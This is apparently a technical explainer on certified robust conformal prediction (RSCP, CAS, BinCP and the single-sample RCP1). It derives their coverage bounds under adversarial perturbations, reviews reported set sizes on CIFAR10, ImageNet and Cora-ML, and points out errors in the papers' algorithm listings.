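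The same inequality works badly at test time. If a label has a probability of zero on every noisy copy, the DKW margin still allows for a 2.3% chance that it scores as high as 1. The shift again raises this to almost 7%, so the label's upper bound is about 0.07. The Bernstein margin for such a label is only 0.002, because its scores never vary. Most wrong labels look like this one, while the scores of true labels are usually more spread out. Zargarbashi and colleagues say this is why CAS benefits so much from correcting at calibration time.

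The split over the K labels is more conservative than the proof requires. As in RSCP+, only the true label's bound matters, so its test score could use the full η/2. The split makes little difference with ten labels, but with a thousand it can roughly double the margin of an impossible label.

### Smoothing data made of zeros and ones

Gaussian noise doesn't suit binary data, such as a list of which words occur in a document. For such data, Zargarbashi and colleagues let an attacker change at most r_a zeros to ones and at most r_d ones to zeros. They use the sparse smoothing of Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020), which flips entries at random, with one probability for zeros and another for ones.

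The two probabilities have to differ because most entries are zeros. Suppose a document contains 50 words from a vocabulary of 3,000. Deleting each word with probability 0.6 and adding each absent word with probability 0.01 leaves about 20 of the original words and adds about 30 new ones. If each absent word were also added with probability 0.6, the noise would add about 1,770.

The worst case has the same structure here, although no formula with Φ applies. The noisy copies of x and x̃ differ in distribution only at the entries the attacker changed. The possible noisy copies fall into r_a + r_d + 1 groups, and within each group the ratio of a copy's probabilities under x and x̃ is constant. To find the highest average a score could have at x̃, the algorithm sets the score to 1 in the group most favourable to x̃, then in the next, and so on until the average at x reaches its required value.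 The groups where the score is 1 replace the half-space. For the CDF bound, CAS repeats the procedure for each cut point, which takes a few milliseconds at most.

The attacker's limits on adding and deleting words differ, so the test-time variant has to swap them. If the attacker added up to three words and deleted one, getting back to the clean document means deleting up to three and adding one.

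To guard against poisoning, Zargarbashi and colleagues use the most cautious threshold that the calibration data could have given before the allowed changes were made. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a later method by Scholten and Günnemann that covers both poisoning and evasion by combining models trained on separate parts of the data.

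### Set sizes without the correction

The 2024 experiments used CIFAR10, ImageNet and Cora-ML, a network of machine-learning papers in which the task is to predict each paper's topic. The image classifiers were ResNets trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25 for CIFAR10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each input and averaged results over 100 randomly chosen calibration sets. They used only 100 to 150 calibration points, reasoning that a user with thousands of labelled examples might do better to train on some of them.

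Most of these results are only asymptotically valid, because they have no correction for sampling error for either method. CAS had smaller prediction sets than RSCP on all three data sets, at every radius and coverage level, with both TPS and APS. The advantage grew with the radius, and Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it as doubling or tripling at larger radii, especially on ImageNet and Cora-ML. RSCP could not handle binary data, so they first extended it with the sparse version of the mean-only bound.

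Both methods exceeded the 90% coverage target on clean CIFAR10 images, but CAS exceeded it by less. Under a PGD attack at r = 0.125, coverage stayed above 90%, and the sets were slightly larger than on clean images. CAS could also certify a larger radius before its average set size exceeded that of ordinary conformal prediction.

The Cora-ML results are only weak evidence about defending a real network of documents, because the model had access to the whole clean graph during training. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski note that a defender in this setting can achieve perfect robustness by remembering the graph. The comparison between the two bounds is still meaningful, since both were evaluated on the same task.

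### Set sizes with the correction

The 2024 paper reports corrected results for evasion only on CIFAR10. CAS kept its average set small at radii where corrected RSCP returned nearly all ten labels, and its set sizes varied less between inputs. In this comparison, each method applied its correction at whichever of the two places gave it smaller sets.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later measured corrected CAS with 2,000 noisy copies, a fifth as many. The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR10 with TPS, for classifiers trained at the σ the score uses. A dash means there is no reported result.

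| Radius r | σ = 0.12, 90% target | σ = 0.25, 90% target | σ = 0.5, 90% target | σ = 0.25, 95% target | σ = 0.5, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.581 | 2.051 | 2.767 | 3.307 | 3.995 |
| 0.12 | 1.839 | 2.183 | 2.948 | 4.077 | 4.165 |
| 0.18 | 2.761 | 2.411 | 3.071 | 5.242 | 4.351 |
| 0.25 | 7.078 | 2.790 | 3.272 | 6.749 | 4.850 |
| 0.37 | – | 3.867 | 3.721 | 9.660 | 5.160 |
| 0.50 | – | 7.824 | 4.215 | 9.948 | 6.439 |
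| 0.75 | – | – | 5.708 | – | 9.287 |

At the 90% target, the best σ in the table is about equal to the radius, whereas a σ of twice the radius worked well for RSCP. Less noise keeps the classifier more accurate, and the tighter bound makes up for the larger r/σ. At the 95% target, though, a σ of about twice the radius is again better at r = 0.12 and r = 0.25.

The prediction sets grow suddenly once the radius is well above σ. With σ = 0.25, increasing r from 0.37 to 0.50 doubles the average set size and raises the measured coverage from 99.1% to 99.9%, although the target is 90%.

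CAS also depends heavily on matching the noise in training to the noise in the score. When the classifier was trained at σ = 0.12 and the score used σ = 0.25, every set contained all ten labels, even at r = 0.06. When the score uses more noise than training did, the lower bounds of many true labels probably drop to zero. Swapping the two noise levels reduced the average set to 2.570 labels at the same radius.

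These figures don't clearly show whether CAS or PTT gives smaller sets. With 2,048 noisy copies, r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, PTT's sets averaged 1.867 labels on CIFAR10, compared with 2.183 for CAS at nearly the same settings. But Yan and colleagues used more than 5,000 labelled images for the holdout and calibration sets together, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski consider unrealistic. The CAS figures come from calibration sets of at most 250 images, and CAS needs no holdout set.

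On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and the usual 90% coverage target, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that the corrected CAS sets contained all 1,000 labels. They therefore compared the methods at 85%, where CAS still gave informative sets. Corrected CAS also needed many more copies on Cora-ML, where its sets shrank considerably as the number of copies grew.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski think the large number of classes is the likely cause, since the failure budget must be split across all of them. This can only be part of the explanation. With η = 0.01 and 2,000 copies, splitting half the budget across 1,000 labels gives an impossible label a Bernstein margin of 0.015, compared with 0.007 if that entire half went to the true label. Either margin makes the set trivial if the threshold is low enough.

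The calibration scores probably matter at least as much. With 100 calibration points, the DKW margin is 0.051, so a true label that exceeds some cut point on only 5% of its noisy copies counts as never exceeding it. At a 90% target, the threshold depends on roughly the hardest tenth of the images. Noise-trained ImageNet classifiers are wrong on more than a third of clean images at this noise level, and for the hardest tenth the true label may rarely get a noticeable probability. The corrected threshold is then close to zero and every label passes. An 85% target lets the method ignore more of these images.

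The problem on ImageNet comes mostly from sampling error, not from the allowance for the attack. Without a correction for this error, the CAS sets there were about as small as those of the later method BinCP. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who invented CAS, wrote in 2025 that it and its predecessors needed an unrealistic amount of computation because they used roughly 10,000 copies per input.

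## Turning the score into a yes-or-no test

RSCP and CAS both bound a label's average score and need many noisy copies to do it well. In binarized conformal prediction (BinCP), Zargarbashi and Bojchevski check whether the label's score reaches a cut-off τ on each noisy copy, instead of estimating an average. They accept the label if it passes on a large enough share of the copies.

### A cut-off and a share

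Let S be any conformity score, such as TPS. BinCP accepts label y at input x when

P[ S(x + v, y) ≥ τ ] ≥ p,

where the probability is over the Gaussian noise v. Raising either τ or p makes the test stricter. The developer chooses one of the two numbers, and calibration sets the other.

Suppose the developer fixes p = 0.6. For each calibration image, BinCP finds the highest cut-off at which the true label still passes, meaning that its score reaches the cut-off on at least 60% of the noisy copies. It then sets τ to the ⌊(n + 1)α⌋-th smallest of these n values. With ten calibration images and an 80% coverage target, this is the second smallest.

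This is ordinary conformal prediction, except that the score of a labelled image is now the 40th percentile of S over its noisy copies. A label enters the set when its 40th percentile is at least τ. The program scores every image the same way, so the new scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call the method a "quantile of quantiles" in their slides. In their paper, they write the inner quantile as the p-quantile, but strictly it is the (1 − p)-quantile. On clean data the guarantee holds for any number of copies, as it did for RSCP.

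We can instead fix τ, use the share of copies that pass as the score, and calibrate p. The two procedures agree if the distribution of scores under the noise has no jumps or gaps. For example, calibrating τ with p = 0.6 and then recalibrating p with that τ gives 0.6 again.

The base score doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1, because BinCP only compares it with a cut-off. This let Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use the network's raw outputs, or logits, which neither RSCP+ nor CAS accepts. But TPS gave smaller sets than logits at every radius they tried.

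### One certificate for all images

On a single noisy copy, the test is a function that equals 1 when the score reaches τ and 0 otherwise. Its average over the noise is the share of copies that pass. The half-space argument covers any function with values between 0 and 1, so a label that passes on a share p of the copies of the clean input passes on a share of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

at every input within r. Such a formula is a binary certificate. For p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5 it gives Φ(0.253 − 0.5) = Φ(−0.247), or about 0.40. The robust version of BinCP leaves τ alone and lowers the required share from 60% to 40%.

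If τ = 0.20, and the classifier gives cat a probability of at least 0.20 on 99% of a picture's noisy copies, dog on 65%, fox on 45% and horse on 10%, then the ordinary set is {cat, dog} and the robust set is {cat, dog, fox}.

The formula's only inputs are p, r and σ, so it is the same for every image, label and classifier. It also increases with p, so applying it to every calibration image's share would lower the shares without changing their order. A developer can therefore take the quantile of the original shares and apply the formula once, to that quantile. This shortcut doesn't work for CAS, because its bound depends on each image's whole distribution of scores.

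RSCP with exact averages already had this convenience, since it only adds r/σ to one threshold. Its bound becomes tight with a yes-or-no score, because a score that averages 0.6 must then be 1 on 60% of the copies and 0 on the rest, and the CDF bound gives the same 0.40. BinCP loses some information earlier, when it treats a copy that scores 0.21 like one that scores 0.95. This seems to do little harm, since the uncorrected sets of BinCP and CAS on ImageNet were about the same size.

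The choice of p made little difference with Gaussian noise, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used 0.6 for images. They used 0.9 for Cora-ML because p matters more with their sparse noise, which deletes each word with probability 0.6 and adds each absent word with probability 0.01. If an attacker deletes three words, the share of noisy copies on which a label passes can fall from 60% to as low as 1.7%, but a share of 90% stays at or above 55%.

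### When the two kinds of certification coincide

The single number above comes from certifying at calibration time. A defender could also start from the perturbed input x̃ and ask how large the clean share might have been. If a label passes on a share p̃ of the copies of x̃, its clean share was at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̃) + r/σ), and the test-time variant keeps the label when this is at least p. Moving r/σ to the other side turns the condition into

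p̃ ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

which is the calibration-time rule. Both variants return the same set.

The step works because the lower bound exactly undoes the upper bound. Lemma 2 in the paper states this as the general condition: for every p,

lower bound( upper bound( p ) ) = p.

The upper bound is over the clean inputs that could have produced x̃, and the lower bound is over the perturbed inputs an attacker could reach from a clean one. For the ℓ2 norm, both sets are balls of the same shape. For word lists the sets differ, because undoing an attack turns additions into deletions, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that the condition still holds. They also prove it for Gaussian and uniform noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues later gave a more general criterion, requiring that the worst-case calculation allow the clean and perturbed points to be swapped.

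The paper's corollary on robust coverage assumes this symmetry condition, but the proof of coverage at calibration time does not need it. A clean share of at least p and a valid, increasing lower bound are enough. The symmetry is needed only to show that the test-time variant is no better.

### Correcting for a finite number of copies

A program counts how many of N noisy copies pass. This count follows a binomial distribution for any classifier, so the developer can use the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k copies pass, the lower bound on the true share of passing copies, with failure probability β, is the share at which k or more passes would have probability β. The upper bound is the share at which k or fewer passes would have probability β.

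BinCP uses a lower bound for the calibration images and an upper bound for each label of the test input. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski split the failure budget η equally among the n calibration points and the K labels, and calibrate at 1 − α + η. The next table shows the effect for p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5, with η = 0.01, 150 calibration points and ten labels. The last column gives the share of copies on which a label must pass to enter the set.

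| Noisy copies, N | Lower bound on the 60% share | After the certificate | Share a label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 150 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 32% |
| no limit | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% |

In the example, 150 copies are enough to keep horse out of the set. With 64 copies, horse gets in.

Yes-or-no data needs fewer copies, even though a score that is always 0 or 1 has the largest variance of any score between 0 and 1 with the same average. This is because most wrong labels almost never pass, and the exact interval is narrow when the pass rate is near zero. If a label passes on none of 150 copies, its upper bound at the table's β is 0.06. Hoeffding's margin would be 0.18, and the Bernstein margin would be 0.16 even though the sample variance is zero.

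The other advantage, probably the larger one on ImageNet, is that the cut-off τ needs no margin. RSCP+ and CAS add a margin to each label's score at test time, which can admit every label when there are a thousand. BinCP applies its margins to shares of copies, so a cut-off of 0.002 can still separate a label that usually has probability 0.005 from one that usually has 0.0001.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski support the switch with a simulation. For scores with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and cut-offs of 0.6 or more, the Clopper–Pearson bound had a smaller error with 100 samples than the Bernstein bound with 250. The set sizes are better evidence, though, because the first error is in a share and the second is in an average score, so the two aren't really comparable.

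When p is fixed, a developer can work out in advance where the correction makes the sets trivial. The sets include every label once the required share falls below the upper bound for a label that never passes, and neither number depends on the data. At r/σ = 1 with 64 copies, the required share is 0.09 and that upper bound is 0.14, so the sets are trivial. With 2,000 copies, they become trivial beyond a radius of about 2.7σ. This fits the APS measurements at σ = 0.25, where the sets were informative at r = 0.50 (2σ) and contained all ten labels at r = 0.75 (3σ).

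### A cut-off chosen from the same noise

This correction may have a gap. The binomial distribution applies when the cut-off is chosen before the noise is drawn, but when p is fixed, τ is computed from the noisy calibration copies. The paper's main proposition uses the number of passes at this τ without addressing the problem. The appendix applies the proposition directly only when τ is fixed in advance. For fixed p, it replaces p with its Clopper–Pearson lower bound, p_low, and says little about why this is allowed.

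It is allowed. Let t be the score that a noisy copy of some image reaches with probability p_low. This score is fixed but unknown. The image's estimated percentile is too high only if it lies above t, which requires at least a share p of the N copies to score above t. The number of copies above t is binomial, and p_low is defined as the chance per copy at which at least pN copies score above t with probability β. So the estimated percentile is a safe cut-off except with probability β.

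The rest of the proof can then follow RSCP+, which also uses a clean estimate that nobody can compute. Let τ(X, Y) be the percentile that the program would get for the true label Y if it drew N noisy copies of the clean test image X.

1. By the rank argument, τ(X, Y) is at least τ, except with probability α − η.
2. The label's exact share at the clean image, counted at τ(X, Y) and therefore also at τ, is at least p_low, except with probability β.
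3. At any x̃ within r, the share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − r/σ), without exception.
4. The upper bound from fresh noise at x̃ is at least the true share there, except with probability β. Calibration is over by then, so τ is a fixed number in this step.

The total is α − η + 2β. This argument uses only two confidence bounds, so β could be η/2 instead of η/(n + K). In the example with 150 copies, a label would then need to pass on about 20% of the copies instead of 13%, which would make the sets smaller without extra computation. As with RSCP+ and CAS, the attacker must fix x̃ before the defender draws the noise.

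The two algorithm listings in the appendix take the calibration quantile at level α, but the proposition requires α − η. A developer who copied the listings could prove coverage of only 1 − α − η, which is 89% instead of 90% when α = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

### Exact shares for the ℓ1 norm

For one kind of noise, a program can compute the shares exactly, so no correction is necessary. Levine and Feizi introduced this noise for classification in 2021. Their method cuts each pixel's brightness range at points 2λ apart, shifts the cuts by a random offset between 0 and 2λ, and gives the network only the interval that contains the pixel's brightness.

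If an attacker changes a pixel by an amount d, the network's input changes only if a cut falls between the old and the new brightness, which has probability at most d/(2λ). Adding up over all pixels, the input changes with probability at most r/(2λ), where r is now the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. A label that passed with probability p therefore still passes with probability at least

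p − r/(2λ).

(The main text of the BinCP paper leaves out the r, but the appendix has it.)

The sum is valid even when the pixels' offsets depend on one another, so a single random number can determine them all. Stored images have only 256 brightness levels, so the number of distinct outcomes is limited, about 255 when 2λ = 1. The program runs the network on each outcome and counts the results. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.25, the required share is then exactly 0.35.

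This was the first robust conformal method to use smoothing without random sampling. On CIFAR10, its sets were considerably smaller than those from Gaussian noise at every ℓ1 radius tested. Since nothing is random at test time, its guarantee covers the whole ball at once. But the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so an ℓ1 attacker is weaker than an ℓ2 attacker with the same radius. For example, a change spread evenly over 100 pixels has an ℓ1 norm ten times its ℓ2 norm.

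### Set sizes

The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR10 for a 90% target, using TPS, with σ = 0.25 in both training and scoring. The results for 2,000 copies come from Zargarbashi and Bojchevski. Those for fewer copies are calculated from later experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues with the same kind of network.

| Radius r | CAS, 2,000 copies | BinCP, 2,000 copies | BinCP, 150 copies | BinCP, 70 copies |
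|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.18 | 2.41 | 2.13 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.37 | 3.87 | 2.86 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 10 | 10 |

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski claim that about 150 copies are enough for small sets on CIFAR10, and the table supports this up to r = 0.37. In that range, BinCP's sets with 150 copies are at most about 0.3 labels larger than those of CAS, and computing them takes less than a tenth as many passes through the network. As the number of copies drops below 150, the sets grow gradually at first and then abruptly. At r = 0.25, the average set had 4.2 labels with 70 copies and practically all ten with 60.

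BinCP's advantage over CAS was larger at a 95% coverage target. At r = 0.25, with 2,000 copies for both methods, prediction sets averaged 6.75 labels under CAS and 3.30 under BinCP.

BinCP also works with less noise than RSCP or CAS. With 2,000 copies per input, setting σ to half the radius worked as well as setting it to the full radius. At r = 0.50, for instance, the sets averaged 3.48 labels with σ = 0.25 and 3.52 with σ = 0.5. With only 150 copies, however, σ = 0.25 gives trivial sets at the same radius, while σ = 0.5 gives sets averaging about 4.6 labels.

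Using more noise in the score than in training hurts both methods, but it hurts BinCP less than CAS. With σ = 0.12 in training and 0.25 in the score, CAS gave only trivial sets, while BinCP averaged 4.9 labels at r = 0.06 and 8.0 at r = 0.50. BinCP probably suffers less because it can lower its cut-off when true labels score badly, which enlarges the sets gradually.

On ImageNet, at the 85% target, BinCP gave smaller sets than CAS for every number of copies that Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tried, though the gap narrowed as the number grew. BinCP's corrected sets were not much larger than its uncorrected ones. At 2,000 copies, splitting the budget among the thousand labels lowers the bound on the 60% share only from about 0.56 to 0.55. On Cora-ML, BinCP again gave smaller sets and, unlike CAS, gained almost nothing from extra copies.

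### PTT as a near-binary score

The definitions of PTT and BinCP suggest that PTT worked largely because it nearly binarizes the score. PTT passes the score's rank through a sigmoid centred at rank c. When the temperature T is small, this is almost a yes-or-no test of whether the score is above the one at rank c. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used T = 0.001 and 200 holdout images when they reproduced RSCP+ with PTT. Ranks then come in steps of 1/200 = 0.005, so before any tie-breaking, the transformed score is at most 0.007 one step below the centre and at least 0.993 one step above it.

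On such a score, RSCP's bound from the average loses almost nothing, because the average determines the whole distribution. RSCP+ with PTT is then close to BinCP with τ fixed in advance, apart from its wider sampling margins. The fixed cut-off would also explain why PTT sometimes produces trivial sets, since calibration may set the required share so low that the margins exceed it. BinCP with p fixed at 0.6 holds the share constant and calibrates the cut-off instead.

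The measured set sizes are consistent with this reading. At r = 0.125 on CIFAR10, RSCP+ with PTT averaged 2.29 labels with 256 copies and 1.87 with 2,048. At nearly the same radius, BinCP averaged about 2.3 with 200 copies and 1.95 with 2,000. But PTT had far more labelled data. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski gave RSCP+ about 380 labelled images, including the 200 for the holdout set, BinCP produced smaller sets.

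They also applied BinCP to the PTT score and found slightly smaller sets than with TPS at the larger radii. The sigmoid can't be the cause, because a strictly increasing function moves every percentile and the cut-off together. BinCP with fixed p therefore returns the same sets with or without it. The gain must come from something else, such as the ties that ranking creates, the random numbers added to break them, or chance.

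## Certifying coverage with a single noisy copy of the input

BinCP still needs about 150 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to estimate how often a label passes its test. In 2025, Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced RCP1 (robust conformal prediction with one sample), which needs no such estimate. It runs the network once per image, on one noisy copy, and certifies the coverage probability rather than each label's score, which earlier methods certify.

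### Ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise once to each calibration image and compute the conformity score of its true label.
2. Replace the target 1 − α by the stricter level 1 − α′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ ).
3. Take the ⌊(n + 1)α′⌋-th smallest of the n scores as the threshold q.
4. Add fresh noise once to the test input and keep every label whose score is at least q.

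For 90% robust coverage, the stricter level is Φ(1.282 + 0.5), or about 96.3%, at r/σ = 0.5 and Φ(1.282 + 1), or about 98.9%, at r/σ = 1. With 1,000 calibration images, q is then the 37th or 11th smallest score, respectively, instead of the 100th.

If (n + 1)α′ is less than 1, the required score doesn't exist and the prediction set is trivial. Avoiding this requires at least 88 calibration points at r/σ = 1, 369 at r/σ = 1.5, and 1,937 at r/σ = 2.

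The algorithm listing in the paper's appendix computes the stricter level but then takes the threshold at the original α. A developer who copied it could prove robust coverage of only Φ(1.282 − 0.5), or about 78%, at r/σ = 0.5. The same guarantee holds for anyone who deliberately keeps the ordinary 90% level. Unlike RSCP's bound τ, this guarantee doesn't depend on the calibration data, so Massena and colleagues' objection doesn't apply.

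### Why the average is enough

The noisy scores of clean images are exchangeable, as RSCP's estimates are. By the rank argument, the true label therefore passes when scored on a noisy copy of the clean test image with probability at least 1 − α′, taken over the images and all the noise.

Now hold everything fixed except the noise on the test image. The threshold q is then just a number, and "the true label's score is at least q" is a yes-or-no test of a noisy copy. Let β be the probability that a noisy copy of the clean test image passes. By the binary certificate that BinCP uses, a noisy copy of any x̃ within r passes with probability at least

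c(β) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ ).

Some images have a β near 1 and others a much lower one. The rank argument only shows that β averages at least 1 − α′, whereas robust coverage depends on the average of c(β). The two are connected because c is convex, meaning that its slope increases. To see this for Gaussian noise, write z = Φ⁻¹(β). By the chain rule, the slope of c at β is

φ(z − r/σ) / φ(z) = exp( z · r/σ − r²/(2σ²) ),

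which grows with z and therefore with β. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Since c is also increasing,

E[ c(β) ] ≥ c( E[β] ) ≥ c(1 − α′) = 1 − α.

Suppose r/σ = 0.5, and β is 0.99 for 90% of images and 0.72 for the other 10%, for an average of 0.963. Under the worst attack, the two pass rates fall to about 0.966 and 0.533. Robust coverage is then their weighted average, 92.3%, which is above the 90% guaranteed by the formula. Robust coverage would be exactly 90% only if every image had the same β and the attack were the worst possible for each. If every label either always passed or never did, robust coverage would stay at 96.3% under any attack within the radius.

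Zargarbashi and colleagues prove convexity for every kind of noise, so RCP1 works with any binary certificate. They also adapt certificates from earlier work on classification to cover other kinds of noise. With Laplace noise of scale λ and an ℓ1 attacker, for example, the chance of missing the true label grows by a factor of at most exp(r/λ), so calibrating at α′ = α · exp(−r/λ) is enough. The paper's appendix has 2 instead of e in this factor, which would make the sets too small, but its derivation gives e.

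### No estimation error, but random sets

The procedure doesn't estimate β, which appears only in the proof. RCP1 returns the result of one noisy test, and its coverage is defined over randomness that includes the noise in that test. It therefore needs no failure budget, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of labels.

For a single image, RCP1 gives a weaker guarantee than RSCP. RSCP's proof shows that, with exact smoothed scores, if the clean image's set contains the true label, so does the set at every x̃ in the ball. RCP1 doesn't guarantee this. Its set for the same image changes from one run to the next, and Zargarbashi and colleagues found that it varies considerably more than BinCP's set with 150 copies.

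The attacker may know the calibration data, the calibration noise and q, because the certificate holds with all of these fixed, but they must not be able to predict the test noise. Suppose a true label passes unless one of 1,000 noise coordinates exceeds 4.12σ in size. The label then passes on about 96.3% of noisy copies. An attacker who has to choose a perturbation of length 0.5σ before the noise is drawn can hardly lower this rate, since any one coordinate is very unlikely to be the large one. An attacker who knows the noise can add the full 0.5σ to the size of the largest coordinate, which succeeds whenever that coordinate already exceeds 3.62σ in size. This happens on about 26% of draws, so coverage falls to about 74%. A service that reused one noise pattern for every query would be open to this attack.

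Fresh noise has its own weakness if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and choose which prediction set to use. The coverage guarantee applies to each query separately and doesn't bound the chance that at least one of many sets omits the true label.

Coverage also varies between calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction, but the certificate magnifies the variation. With about 200 calibration points and r/σ = 0.5, clean coverage typically varies by 1.3 percentage points. The slope of c near 96.3% is a little over 2, so the robust coverage guaranteed for a given calibration set varies by almost three points.

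### Set sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared RCP1 with BinCP on CIFAR-10, using the simple score TPS and the same noise-trained ResNet for both. The table gives average set sizes for a 90% coverage target and σ = 0.5. The second and third columns are calculated from the formula for the stricter level.

| Radius r | Calibration level | Fewest calibration points | RCP1, 1 copy | BinCP, 70 copies | BinCP, 150 copies |
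|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 12 | 2.68 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 15 | 2.94 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.18 | 95.0% | 19 | 3.24 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 | 3.74 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.37 | 97.8% | 46 | 4.50 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 88 | 5.30 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 369 | 10 | 10 | 5.9 |

RCP1 with one copy gives smaller sets than BinCP with 150 copies when r is at most 0.25, and larger sets when r is greater. It does not match BinCP when computation is plentiful, and isn't presented as doing so. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, RCP1's sets averaged 4.18 labels, compared with 2.39 for BinCP with 2,000 copies.

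The sets at r = 0.75 are trivial because the experiments used too few calibration images. They used 10% of 2,048 images, about 205, but the stricter level requires 369. The same shortage explains the other trivial results. At a 95% target and r = 0.50, the minimum is 244 images, and every set contained all ten labels. At an 85% target and r = 0.75, the minimum is only about 180, so 205 images were enough, and the sets averaged 6.28 labels. More calibration images would extend RCP1's range, although the sets at these levels would still be large.

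Even before that limit is reached, the threshold depends on very few images. At r = 0.50, the threshold is the second smallest of about 205 scores, and the average set size varied by 0.7 labels between calibration sets.

The adaptive score, APS, gave slightly larger sets than TPS at small radii (2.98 labels compared with 2.70 at r = 0.06), but the difference nearly disappeared at larger radii.

On ImageNet at a 90% coverage target, where corrected CAS returned every label, RCP1 gave informative sets with one noisy copy per image. The next table shows their sizes for a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5.

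| Radius r | Average set size | Sets with one label or none | Sets with at most ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14.0 | 14% | 63% |
| 0.12 | 18.2 | 12% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 8% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 98.5 | 4% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 275 | 1% | 12% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

At r = 0.25, the sets contain 34 labels on average, but 43% of them have ten or fewer. Zargarbashi and colleagues place RCP1 between BinCP with 64 copies and BinCP with 128 copies on this data set.

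The sets at r = 1.00 are probably trivial because there were again too few calibration points. At r/σ = 2, the method requires 1,937. The experiment seems to have used about 1,000, although its description, read literally, gives 5,000. Measured coverage varied between runs about as much as it would with 1,000 points, and about twice as much as it would with 5,000.

### Larger models

A method that needs only one pass can use a much larger network. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried a pipeline in which a diffusion model removes the noise and a vision transformer then classifies the result. For ImageNet, the diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the transformer has 305 million. The transformer classifies 88.6% of clean images correctly.

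On one H100 graphics card, this pipeline took 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images with one copy each, and 71 minutes with 128 copies. Processing 5,000 images took just under three minutes with one copy and almost six hours with 128. On CIFAR-10, with smaller models, 1,000 images took about one second with one copy and 2 minutes 19 seconds with 128.

The better classifier also gives smaller sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that RCP1 with the large pipeline takes considerably less compute than BinCP with the ResNet, but their total running times don't support that for ImageNet. Those times imply about 33 milliseconds for one pass through the large pipeline and 0.2 milliseconds for one ResNet pass, so RCP1 with the large pipeline takes about as long as BinCP with 160 copies on the ResNet. RCP1 does clearly save time over BinCP when both use the large pipeline.

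### Regression and other kinds of error

The proof uses only the event that the true label's score is at least q, so it also applies when the labels are numbers. In regression, the score can be the negative of the distance between a candidate value y and the model's prediction. RCP1 then returns an interval centred on the prediction for the noisy test input, with a half-width taken from the prediction errors on noisy calibration inputs at the stricter level. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who presented RCP1 at NeurIPS 2025, describe it as independent of the task but report no regression experiments.

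They do test an extension to conformal risk control, a 2022 generalisation of conformal prediction by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others. It replaces the event of missing the true label with any loss L between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the user turns a dial t towards caution. The procedure chooses the least cautious t for which

[ L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1 ] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(t) is the loss on calibration input i. The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the test input. If all the inputs are exchangeable, the expected loss on the test input is at most α. Ordinary coverage is the special case in which L is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise.

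The robust version adds noise once to each input and lowers the permitted risk from α to Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). The smoothing bound holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, so the proof for coverage also applies to risk.

The experiment used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with a class label for every pixel. The task was to mask every region that might contain a given class, such as cars, and the loss was the share of that class's pixels left unmasked. With a permitted risk of 15%, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, the stricter target is about 10%. With this target, the average mask for cars grew from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image, and the loss fell from 14.0% to 8.3%. Cars fill 5.4% of the image. Pedestrians fill only 1.6%, but their robust mask covered 25%. These figures come from a single run with 100 calibration images.

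### Heavy sampling at calibration only

Single-copy calibration is wasteful because it measures only the average of β and must assume the worst-case distribution with that average. A developer calibrates once but may serve millions of queries, so sampling heavily at calibration adds little to the total computation. *Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction* (ICML 2026) therefore draws many noisy copies of each calibration input and only one, or very few, of each test input.

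In their November 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues state a general calibration rule of this type for conformal risk control. Applied to coverage, it works as follows. For a candidate threshold q, let mᵢ be the share of noisy copies of calibration image i on which the true label's score falls below q. An attack can raise this share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(mᵢ) + r/σ). The rule chooses the highest q for which

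[ 1 + sum of Φ( Φ⁻¹(mᵢ) + r/σ ) over all i ] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

It applies the certificate to each image and then averages, so it no longer needs Jensen's inequality.

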